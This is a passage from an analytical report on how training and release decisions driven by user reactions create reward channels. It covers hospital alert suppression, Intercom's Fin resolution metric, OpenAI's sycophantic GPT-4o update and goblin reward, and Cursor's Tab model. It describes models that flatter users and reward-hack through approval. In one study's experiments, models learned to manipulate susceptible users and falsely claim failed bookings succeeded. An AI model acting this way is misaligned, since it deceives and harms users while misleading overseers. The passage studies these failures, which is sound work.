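Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, applied the idea to drug safety. The team, based mainly at Taipei Medical University, trained models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered an alert at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The models predicted whether the physician would accept the alert from inputs that included the diagnosis, the drug and the physician's identity. The best model had an AUROC of 0.94.

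That score probably overstates how well the model would work for a newly hired doctor. Poly and colleagues split the prescriptions at random, so the same physicians could appear in both the training and test data, whereas the New York team kept each clinician's alerts in one set. The Taiwanese model also missed about 13% of the alerts that physicians accepted. A missed vaccine reminder can reappear at the next visit, but a missed drug alert may mean the patient takes the wrong medicine.

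Poly and colleagues did not deploy the model. They proposed either hiding alerts that it predicted a physician would reject or showing them as passive notices that do not interrupt. They also proposed emailing each physician a weekly report of all their alerts. A passive notice would at least let the physician accept the advice in time, whereas the weekly email might arrive after the patient had started the drug.

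Few hospitals have tested such systems rigorously. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, reviewed 75 studies and found that learned suppression had worked at single sites. They found no multi-site randomised trial with drug harm as its main outcome. Their search ended in March 2024, so the review does not cover later trials.

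### Why a dismissal is a riskier label than an outcome

Alert suppression is closer to optimising for a reaction than retraining on patients' outcomes is, because the reaction is the label. The New York system implemented much the same design as the advertising company's planned filter for engineers' alerts, and it creates the same partly hidden reward channel. The hospital probably did not intend to favour alerts that are quick to deal with, or to withhold reminders from the doctors who most often overlook them.

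Suppressing alerts also removes the evidence that could correct the model. A vaccine ordered without a reminder would still count under the New York label. But a clinician can't accept an alert that never appeared, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that responses to suppressed alerts "cannot be measured". If a staff shortage makes a clinician ignore more alerts for a month, the model's low estimate can therefore persist after the staff return, as the insurer's low estimates did for claims it never investigated.

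The New York pilot's design partly protected it against this. In the weeks when the system was off, every alert appeared, so the model kept receiving responses to the kinds of alert it would have hidden. A permanent system would lose this protection unless it showed some low-scoring alerts at random.

### Do most dismissed alerts deserve it?

Supporters of suppression can reply that clinicians are usually right to dismiss alerts, so a model that learns from their dismissals mostly learns good judgement. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49–96% of alerts, often with good reason. Alruwaili and colleagues report a rate above 90% for drug interaction alerts. If nearly all of these alerts were useful, hospitals would presumably see far more harm than they do.

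Clinicians' explanations support the reply. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and two physicians summarise the comments that clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center left when overriding eight different alerts. Many of the reasons were sensible. Clinicians rejected a prompt to prevent blood clots because the patient was bleeding or about to have a procedure, and they rejected a flu vaccine reminder because the patient had declined or it was the wrong season.

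These reasons call for different responses, but a model trained on dismissals treats them alike. If a patient declines a vaccine today, the reminder should probably return later. If the clinician writes "defer to primary team", it should go to someone else. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which staff kept rejecting a recommendation for insulin because the patient was already on it. Investigators found that an error in the alert's logic caused it to miss some earlier doses. A suppression model would have hidden many of the faulty alerts and left the error uncorrected. Vanderbilt also had people review its alerts with the clinicians who received them, which cut unnecessary alerts by 15%. The reduction was smaller than in New York, but someone checked whether each change made medical sense.

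The comments cannot be used to estimate how often clinicians were right, because they come only from people who took the time to write one and the study did not check them against what later happened to the patients.

Ancker and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt, since they found that acceptance depends on more than an alert's merit. They analysed 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated for the same patient. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. A model trained on these responses would partly learn which clinicians were working and how many reminders they received.

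The same finding also supports showing fewer alerts, since clinicians may pay more attention to those that remain. Vaccine orders in the New York pilot showed no sign of this, but the pilot reduced only one alert among many. Removing repeat alerts would be a way to test this without learning from dismissals.

Settling the question would take data on patient outcomes rather than clicks. A hospital could let the model choose which alerts to hide, show a random share of those anyway, and compare the two groups' outcomes. If the patients whose doctors saw the alerts did no better, the dismissals were mostly justified. To find out whether fewer alerts make clinicians more attentive, the hospital would also have to randomise whole clinics, because attention to one alert depends on how many others arrive.

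For drug alerts, such a trial would have to be very large. If hiding an alert leads to harm once in 1,000 cases and showing it halves that risk, a trial would need about 47,000 alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital in Taiwan recorded alerts on 9,213 prescriptions in ten months, so it would need more than eight years even if the model marked every one of them for hiding. Vaccine reminders would be easier to start with, because a hospital could, after a year, count how many patients in each group had been vaccinated.

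## Customer-service agents scored on conversations that never reach a person

When a customer gets an answer from the customer-service agent Fin and leaves without asking for more help, the system records the problem as solved. Silence therefore counts as success, whereas the New York alert model counted a clinician's silence as a sign that the alert was unwanted.

Fin is a product of the software company Intercom, which has since renamed itself Fin. Businesses pay the company to have Fin answer their customers' questions. By March 2026, the product was handling more than two million conversations a week, according to VentureBeat.

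Intercom reports to these businesses a resolution rate, which is the share of conversations that Fin resolves without a person, and an escalation rate (Intercom's "routed to team" rate), which is the share that Fin hands to the business's staff. A conversation usually counts as resolved if the customer asks for nothing more after Fin answers. A version that escalates less will therefore tend to score higher, whether customers leave because they got what they needed or because they gave up.

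### When Fin escalates and when Intercom charges

A model called the escalation router reads the conversation and decides whether Fin should answer, offer to fetch a person or hand over at once. The router also applies each business's own rules, such as handing over anyone who is angry about a bill (Yarullin, 2025, *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*). By default, Fin escalates when a customer asks for a person or seems frustrated. Intercom's *Optimizing Fin AI Agent for customer escalation and interaction* also advises businesses on reducing unnecessary escalations, partly by improving the help articles Fin uses.

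Sher describes the current charges in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. A resolution is *confirmed* if the customer says the answer helped, and *assumed* if the customer leaves without asking for anything more. According to Fin's pricing page, Intercom waits 24 hours after the last answer before it assumes a resolution. Either kind costs the business $0.99, at most once per conversation. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period.

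Intercom doesn't charge for ordinary escalations, but it charges the same $0.99 for a handover that the business has built into a step-by-step procedure. It charges nothing if the customer ignores a clarifying question, because Fin has not yet given an answer. It does charge if a frustrated customer leaves after an answer, or if the business's staff step in before the customer has asked for more help. On Intercom's own help desk, even a request for a person can count as a resolution if the business has told Fin to collect details first and the customer stops replying at that point.

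### What customers say, and what their silence means

Fin often asks whether an answer helped. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) describes a small model that detects whether the customer's reply contains positive, negative or no feedback, whether the customer has another question, and whether the conversation is over. Intercom trained it on 900,000 exchanges in English from about 5,000 apps and tested it on another 99,000. The labels came from the large language model that already did this job, and the small model matched its feedback labels 96.5% of the time.

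The large model makes mistakes too, so Intercom used Claude 4 Sonnet to judge 5,000 of the exchanges. Going by Claude's labels, about 14% of the replies that the large model had labelled positive were not, and it had missed about 23% of the negative ones. The small model did about as well. In one exchange, Fin said that only a person could unlock the customer's card and asked if that was what the customer was looking for. The customer replied "Yes please", accepting the offer of a person, and the large model recorded the reply as positive feedback.

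Confirmed resolutions can be wrong. A post on Intercom's forum, *Customizing Fin's "Did that help?" auto-reply for complex workflows*, complains that customers click "Yes" out of politeness and Fin closes the ticket before they have supplied the details it needs.

Intercom did not report how often customers answer the question. Its precision and recall figures imply that roughly a quarter of the replies in the test contained feedback, but the test included only customers who replied, so it cannot show what silence meant. Intercom's rules count silence as an assumed resolution.

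*Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) describes a late-2024 experiment in which Intercom delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in 10% of conversations. The resolution rate rose by up to 2 percentage points, mainly through assumed resolutions, which require Fin to deliver an answer but don't require anyone to read it. Tabacof had expected the rise, reasoning that more people would give up during the wait.

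Confirmed resolutions also rose, by 0.4 points at the longer delays, and negative feedback did not increase. Tabacof's best explanation is that a slower reply seems more human or more carefully considered. Some of the gain may therefore have come from happier customers, but none came from better answers, since only the timing had changed. Intercom made Fin faster anyway, and now corrects its tests for differences in speed.

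### Complaints about assumed resolutions

In January 2025, forum user bosbeest (2025) complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that Intercom charged for conversations in which Fin had been wrong. The user's company makes photography equipment for venues such as theme parks, where a fault means lost sales and a growing queue. When its support staff saw Fin suggesting useless steps and intervened, Intercom still counted the conversation as resolved by Fin. During a server outage, bosbeest wrote, each such reply cost a dollar. bosbeest's company could avoid the charge only by letting customers try the wrong advice until they asked for a person.

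An Intercom support engineer agreed that stepping in should count as good judgement and passed the complaint on. At an event on May 21, Intercom announced that it would not charge for a conversation if a teammate replied after Fin. A few days later, bosbeest (2025) posted a count of the company's last four weeks in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*. Fin had taken part in 40 tickets and marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest judged 9 of those 16 unsolved. That leaves 7 of 40 resolved, or 17.5%, although bosbeest wrote 12.5%. Intercom then withdrew the announcement as a mistake and apologised. Under the current rules, it still charges when a teammate replies after Fin.

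This is one dissatisfied business's judgement of 16 tickets. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of unsolved tickets could be from about 30% to 80%. The complaint about staff doesn't depend on that figure, because Intercom's rules confirm it. A conversation can still count as a success after a support worker corrects Fin, even though the correction is strong evidence that Fin's answer was wrong.

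### Does a resolution only set the bill?

The pricing rules would create a reward channel only if resolutions also affected how Intercom trains Fin or which versions it keeps, because billing alone does not change the model.

Intercom chooses between versions of Fin using A/B tests, which randomly assign live conversations to the current version or a new one and compare the results. Patel (2025), in *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin*, names resolution rate as the primary measure of success in tests of a new document-search model. Yarullin (2025), in *How We Built a World-Class Reranker for Fin*, reports that a new model for ranking documents raised the resolution rate in a test on 1.5 million conversations. The current escalation router also raised the resolution rate. According to Fin's *Why not just ship it*, every change, even a one-line edit to a prompt, has to pass such a test.

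These tests meet all three conditions for a reward channel that works through release decisions. Fin's answers influence whether customers leave, their departures count towards the score, and a higher score helps a version stay in service. The channel is only partly hidden, because Intercom chose resolution rate as a goal. The hidden part is that a version can score higher by making people give up, which Intercom did not choose to reward. There is no public evidence that a version has won a test this way, although the delay experiment shows that the score can rise without the answers improving.

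The evidence on training is less complete. In 2025, Intercom announced on Fin's custom models page a plan to learn "from every successful resolution", starting with the models that find and rank documents. That September, it reported that both finished models had learned mainly from another language model's judgements of relevance. Confirmed resolutions affected only a test set for the ranking model. In that set, Yarullin's team moved the documents Fin had cited in those conversations to the top of the correct ranking.

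Later accounts give resolutions a larger role. In an interview on the podcast The Experimentation Edge, Tabacof said the company had trained its ranking models to maximise resolution rate, among other measures. VentureBeat reported that Intercom used reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes to train Apex 1.0, the model it introduced in March 2026 to write Fin's answers. Neither account specifies whether a customer leaving silently earns a reward in training, so saying that it does would be an inference. The use of assumed resolutions for billing and in A/B tests, however, is documented.

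### Two versions of the same agent

Suppose Intercom tests two versions on 100 conversations each, and every customer gets at least one answer. Customers who give up leave without complaining, and nobody returns. The numbers are invented:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solved by the agent | 50 | 45 |
| Escalated to a person | 40 | 25 |
| Customer gives up | 10 | 30 |
| Resolutions if silence counts | 60 | 75 |
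| Charge at $0.99 each | $59.40 | $74.25 |

Version B solves fewer problems and loses three times as many customers, but it has a higher resolution rate and earns Intercom 25% more. If staff can solve the escalated cases, version A leaves 10 customers without help and version B leaves 30. A router that is slightly slower to offer a transfer to a person could cause this difference, even if neither version has learned to drive people away.

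In the podcast interview, Tabacof acknowledged that Intercom cannot know whether someone who leaves without feedback got help, and warned that a rise in resolutions might come only from customers the agent had turned away. To guard against this, Intercom also checks measures such as positive feedback and customer satisfaction.

Positive feedback would show that version B solves fewer problems. If 30% of customers with a solved problem say so, and nobody else does, version A gets 15 confirmed resolutions per 100 conversations and version B gets 13.5. A test would need about 8,500 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and Intercom can collect millions in a few days.

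But confirmed resolutions count only satisfied customers, so they don't show how many gave up. A version that solved 52 problems, escalated 18 and lost 30 would beat version A on both total and confirmed resolutions, despite losing three times as many customers. The router also raised both figures in its A/B test, which makes a real improvement likely but doesn't show whether more people gave up.

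### What the safeguards would catch

If the same share r of lost customers returns to the original conversation in each version, deducting reopened conversations puts version A ahead only when r is more than three-quarters. Version A is left with 60 − 10r resolutions and version B with 75 − 30r, which are equal at r = 0.75. The customers would also have to return before the test ended. One who comes back two weeks later still cancels the charge, but may be too late to affect which version Intercom keeps.

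Customers who return by another route are harder to count. In the Intercom forum post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) pointed out that someone who emails or phones three days later starts a new conversation that isn't linked to the first. The poster, who was considering building a product to check resolutions, asked if anyone had measured how often this happens, but nobody in the thread gave a rate. Another user suggested matching records by customer and looking for any contact within 72 hours, then within seven days. Someone would still have to read a sample of the matches, because some of those customers will have a new problem.

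Intercom has said that satisfaction surveys cover less than 10% of its customers' experience, and people who have given up may be especially unlikely to fill one in. In the delay experiment, satisfaction scores showed no clear change. Intercom now also offers an AI-generated score for every conversation, based on resolution, sentiment and service quality, but a customer who leaves quietly may provide little information to score.

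Happy customers can also be wrong about what happened. Tabacof's team found that giving Fin more of the conversation history made it more helpful but also more likely to make false promises. Changing the prompt removed the false promises and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. A customer who hears that a refund is on its way may say thank you and leave, even if Fin never issued it. In the same forum thread, one user recommended checking such conversations against payment records.

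Sampled review is the most direct of these checks. The customer gave up in one-sixth of version A's resolutions and two-fifths of version B's. If reviewers could recognise these cases, reading about 55 randomly chosen resolutions from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a transcript often ends with Fin's answer, so the reviewer may be able to judge only whether the answer looks right. Contacting a random sample of the silent customers would be better, though some would not reply.

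Businesses that have reviewed their own conversations report very different results. A user in evidueMaker's thread had audited Fin at a business with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of false resolutions. The user thought that in most of these, Fin had given a good answer that the customer did not follow or did not like. This rate is far lower than bosbeest's 9 in 16, but the two used somewhat different criteria. The user mostly blamed the customer when a good answer did not help, while bosbeest objected to any ticket that Fin had not solved, including those that staff had to resolve.

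## ChatGPT updates shaped by user ratings and a style reward

Fin's resolution rate counts a customer's silence as success. ChatGPT's users can respond more directly, by giving an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on these ratings. The company withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have corrected them. A year later, OpenAI explained that its newer models kept mentioning goblins because of another reward, which the company had designed itself.

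### How the flattering update passed its review

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers often tested many small changes separately and then combined them into one candidate. They first trained the candidate on example answers written by people or existing models, then used reinforcement learning, with several reward signals to score its responses.

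The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that the changes, though each had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

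Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the weight that goes to approval, the totals are:

honest = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest and flattering responses score equally when the weight on approval, w, is 1/3. A change that moves a fifth of the total weight to approval leaves the honest response ahead, 0.74 to 0.66. Two such changes together put the flattering response ahead, 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested each change separately would see no problem.

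OpenAI then reviewed the candidate in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat and personality on fixed test sets | Generally good, but none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Expert testing | How the model came across in use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
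| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |

The testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

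### Approval as both the reward and the test

Training rewarded responses that users tended to approve of, and the A/B test then measured user approval again. If users rate flattery more highly than it deserves, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result. The test could still have caught a slow or broken model, or a training run that failed to please users, but it could not show that pleasing users was the wrong thing to reward.

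This case meets all three conditions for a hidden reward channel, through both the reward and the release decision. The channel was only partly hidden, because OpenAI chose user feedback as a signal but did not choose to reward flattery. Fortune noted at the time that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly rules out sycophancy.

A live test can catch a mistake in the reward if the test measures something different. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the reward for Meta's social chatbot came mainly from trained annotators' preferences, while the A/B tests measured how often and how much people used the chatbot over seven days. For version 12, the reward model scored the new responses above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, up from the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, the number of people using the chatbot barely rose, and those who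 did used it 2.9% less. The team concluded that it had trained the model too hard against the reward, and capped this win rate at 65% for later versions.

Meta's A/B test also failed to flag a problem while usage was rising. Version 11 of the chatbot used many more emojis than before, but it raised usage per active user by 18.2%. The team corrected the emojis only after version 12, when usage fell and a separate emoji count also indicated a problem.

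### Usage figures and the return to an older version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours.

The public objected to a model that people in the A/B test had liked, and the reason is unclear. Flattery may be pleasant in a single answer but become irritating once people notice the pattern. Another possibility is that the people who complained were unlike the average user, who may have gone on liking the model. OpenAI's account includes no figures that would settle this.

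For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, then compared these in A/B tests. Four employees said the winner, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI gave more weight to the performance metrics than to this objection and chose HH.

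By then, the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson defended it as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful, which is reasonable, but people also come back to things that are bad for them. In a month-long study of 981 people that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, but the finding makes a rising return rate hard to interpret.

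The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG's responses as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback keeps any faults that the restored version already had.

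The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two responses, in addition to ratings from the thumbs buttons. ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day. Pre-release versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Such training may help explain why GG was sycophantic too, although neither report makes that connection.

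Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are better evidence of the stakes than of the April update's effects, because HH was in general use for only a few days and the cases cannot show what would have happened with a less agreeable model.

### What OpenAI changed

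After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give expert testing more weight, and let volunteers try some models before launch. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. This last promise matters most for the reward channel because it lets testers stop a release whether or not users like the model.

The models did become less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, cites OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and in early real use excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that a further update in October 2025, made with the help of more than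 170 mental health experts, cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. These figures do not show how OpenAI now handles testers' objections to a model that users like.

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that fans had once saved GPT-4o from removal and were trying to recreate it as they faced losing it again. Users' attachment to a model can therefore keep it in service longer, even when nobody uses their ratings for training.

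### Training on the approval of simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its case cannot show how much of the flattery came from ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, only on simulated ratings. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model. Training then made responses with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

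Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | Any reply that did not admit the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A user who took the action and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
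| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which most users rewarded good advice and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of the harmful wish. The model learned to encourage the harmful wish in the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else. It identified the 2% from their background descriptions, even when those descriptions did not call them gullible.

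A small minority can have this effect because a model that can tell users apart does not have to choose between them. Suppose the susceptible 2% give a thumbs-up to 90% of encouraging answers and 40% of honest ones, while everyone else gives one to 10% and 70%. Average approval then depends on the model's policy:

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.4% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 11.6% |
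| Encouraging only with the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

An A/B test between the first and third policies would show a gain of one percentage point. With about 33,000 ratings for each version, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, and it would probably release the manipulative version as a small improvement. These ratings are also invented, but the problem does not depend on the exact values, because the same average gain can come from slightly better answers for everyone or from much worse treatment of a few people who like it.

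Williams and colleagues tried remedies that worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in therapy-style talk, even when that data made up as much as three-quarters of the training set. It improved the model's scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but steered people away from making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

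Farquhar and colleagues prevented coded signals in their loan experiment by limiting how far ahead the model was rewarded. That limit would not solve this problem, because the conversations lasted only one or two turns and the approval that rewarded the harm came immediately. Training over up to ten turns did not make the harm much worse, though Williams and colleagues attributed this to unstable training.

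The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the prompts that determined what those users rewarded, and they called the setup for risky actions unrealistic. The results show what training can do when ratings are exploitable, but the study did not measure how many real ratings are.

### What real ratings reward

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They flagged conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as those where Claude confirmed a persecution story or wrote every message in a user's romantic relationship. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

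Ratings were lower when users showed regret, as some did after sending messages Claude had drafted. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings, probably because those users had not noticed anything wrong. This suggests that ratings can correct harms only if users recognise them before rating the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a better answer, so the ratings may partly reflect who has these conversations. They also used a standard preference model, which is trained to predict people's preferences and serves as a reward in training, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite harm. Picking from more responses did not change the rate of harmful ones much. A company can apparently train a reward that is less biased than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings,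 although this one did not discourage harm either.

A model also needs information about users to treat susceptible ones differently, and memory features provide it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. But neither of these studies trained a model on real users' ratings, so the targeting that Williams and colleagues found has been shown only with simulated users.

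### Where the goblins came from

The second ChatGPT case concerns the model's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked them to include the word. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

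The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a per-response rate about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference but not why the mentions became more common from one model to the next.

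OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow these personalities. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

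Comparing outputs for the same task matters because goblins come up more often in some tasks than in others. For example, 100 responses to a question about a fantasy game might all score 0.8, while 100 responses to a question about taxes all score 0.5. If goblins appear in 40 of the game responses and two of the tax responses, the responses with goblins average 0.79 and those without average 0.61, even though goblins don't affect the reward. Comparing responses within each task correctly shows no difference.

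OpenAI did not report how many datasets it audited or how large the differences were. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the reward did not depend on the words, 16 or more of 21 would be positive by chance about 1.3% of the time, assuming the datasets were independent. The result is unlikely to be an accident, though it would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had tested this signal alone instead of picking out the most striking of several. The comparison also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or a playful style that often included them, but training would make goblins more common in either case.

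### How the habit outlived the personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that, during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the prompt. It concluded that the behavior had transferred, which is plausible because the same parameters produce both kinds of response. A training run that removed only this reward would have been stronger evidence, but the account doesn't describe one.

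The habit could also spread through reused outputs. OpenAI sometimes uses responses that a model wrote during reinforcement learning as example answers in later training. If some of those responses mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even if the original reward has been removed. A search of the example answers for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

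OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and in its training it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them. (A company with a training cycle measured in hours, such as the maker of the code editor Cursor, could start a corrected run sooner, but it might also release many affected versions before noticing.)

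### Ratings as a reward and complaints as a warning

The goblin case involved a feedback loop and an unintended reward, but on OpenAI's account it was not a hidden reward channel. OpenAI had designed the score that favoured goblins to reward a style, and it could rise without any reaction from users. Complaints from users and reports from employees instead led OpenAI to count the words. With GPT-4o, by contrast, users' approval was part of the reward, and complaints became decisive only after the release.

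Flattery is also harder to count than goblins, because it has no single telltale word. Bhattacharjee and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. They then made much the same kind of paired comparison on three public datasets of human choices. The gap below is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

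| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was small, and much of it appeared where the user was right, which weakens the claim that people always reward flattery. But the preference was strong for wrong claims about morals or relationships on Chatbot Arena, whose voters are probably the most similar of the three groups to ChatGPT's users. A company that trains on user ratings would need to make this comparison on its own data, because the result depends on who is rating and what they are asked to judge.

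Removing user ratings from the reward would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model against scores from an automated judge, using values such as empathy and supportiveness, which they chose as likely to favour agreement. Emphasising these values instead of suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, while randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The Nerdy reward was also a designed score with an unplanned side effect.

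We can't infer the source of a reward from the behaviour it produces. If users had liked the goblins and given them a thumbs-up, a reward based on ratings could have spread the same habit, and that reward would have been a hidden reward channel. OpenAI's audit could have detected this too, if it scored the user-feedback signal separately from the others.

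## Cursor's coding models trained on developers' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor of the same name, also trains its models on users' reactions and can release new versions several times a day. It published its accounts of this training before SpaceX bought the company, a purchase completed in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

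### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, predicts a developer's next action and shows it as a suggestion, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Developers find wrong suggestions distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

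One solution is a separate filter that decides whether to show a suggestion. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, including whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. The Tab team's best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the developer would accept the suggestion.

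Cursor instead trained Tab itself with a policy gradient method. Such methods let a model vary its behaviour at random, then make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, then:

expected reward for a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

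The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion. Without this, finishing a single word would earn as much as correctly writing ten lines, with a much lower risk of rejection.

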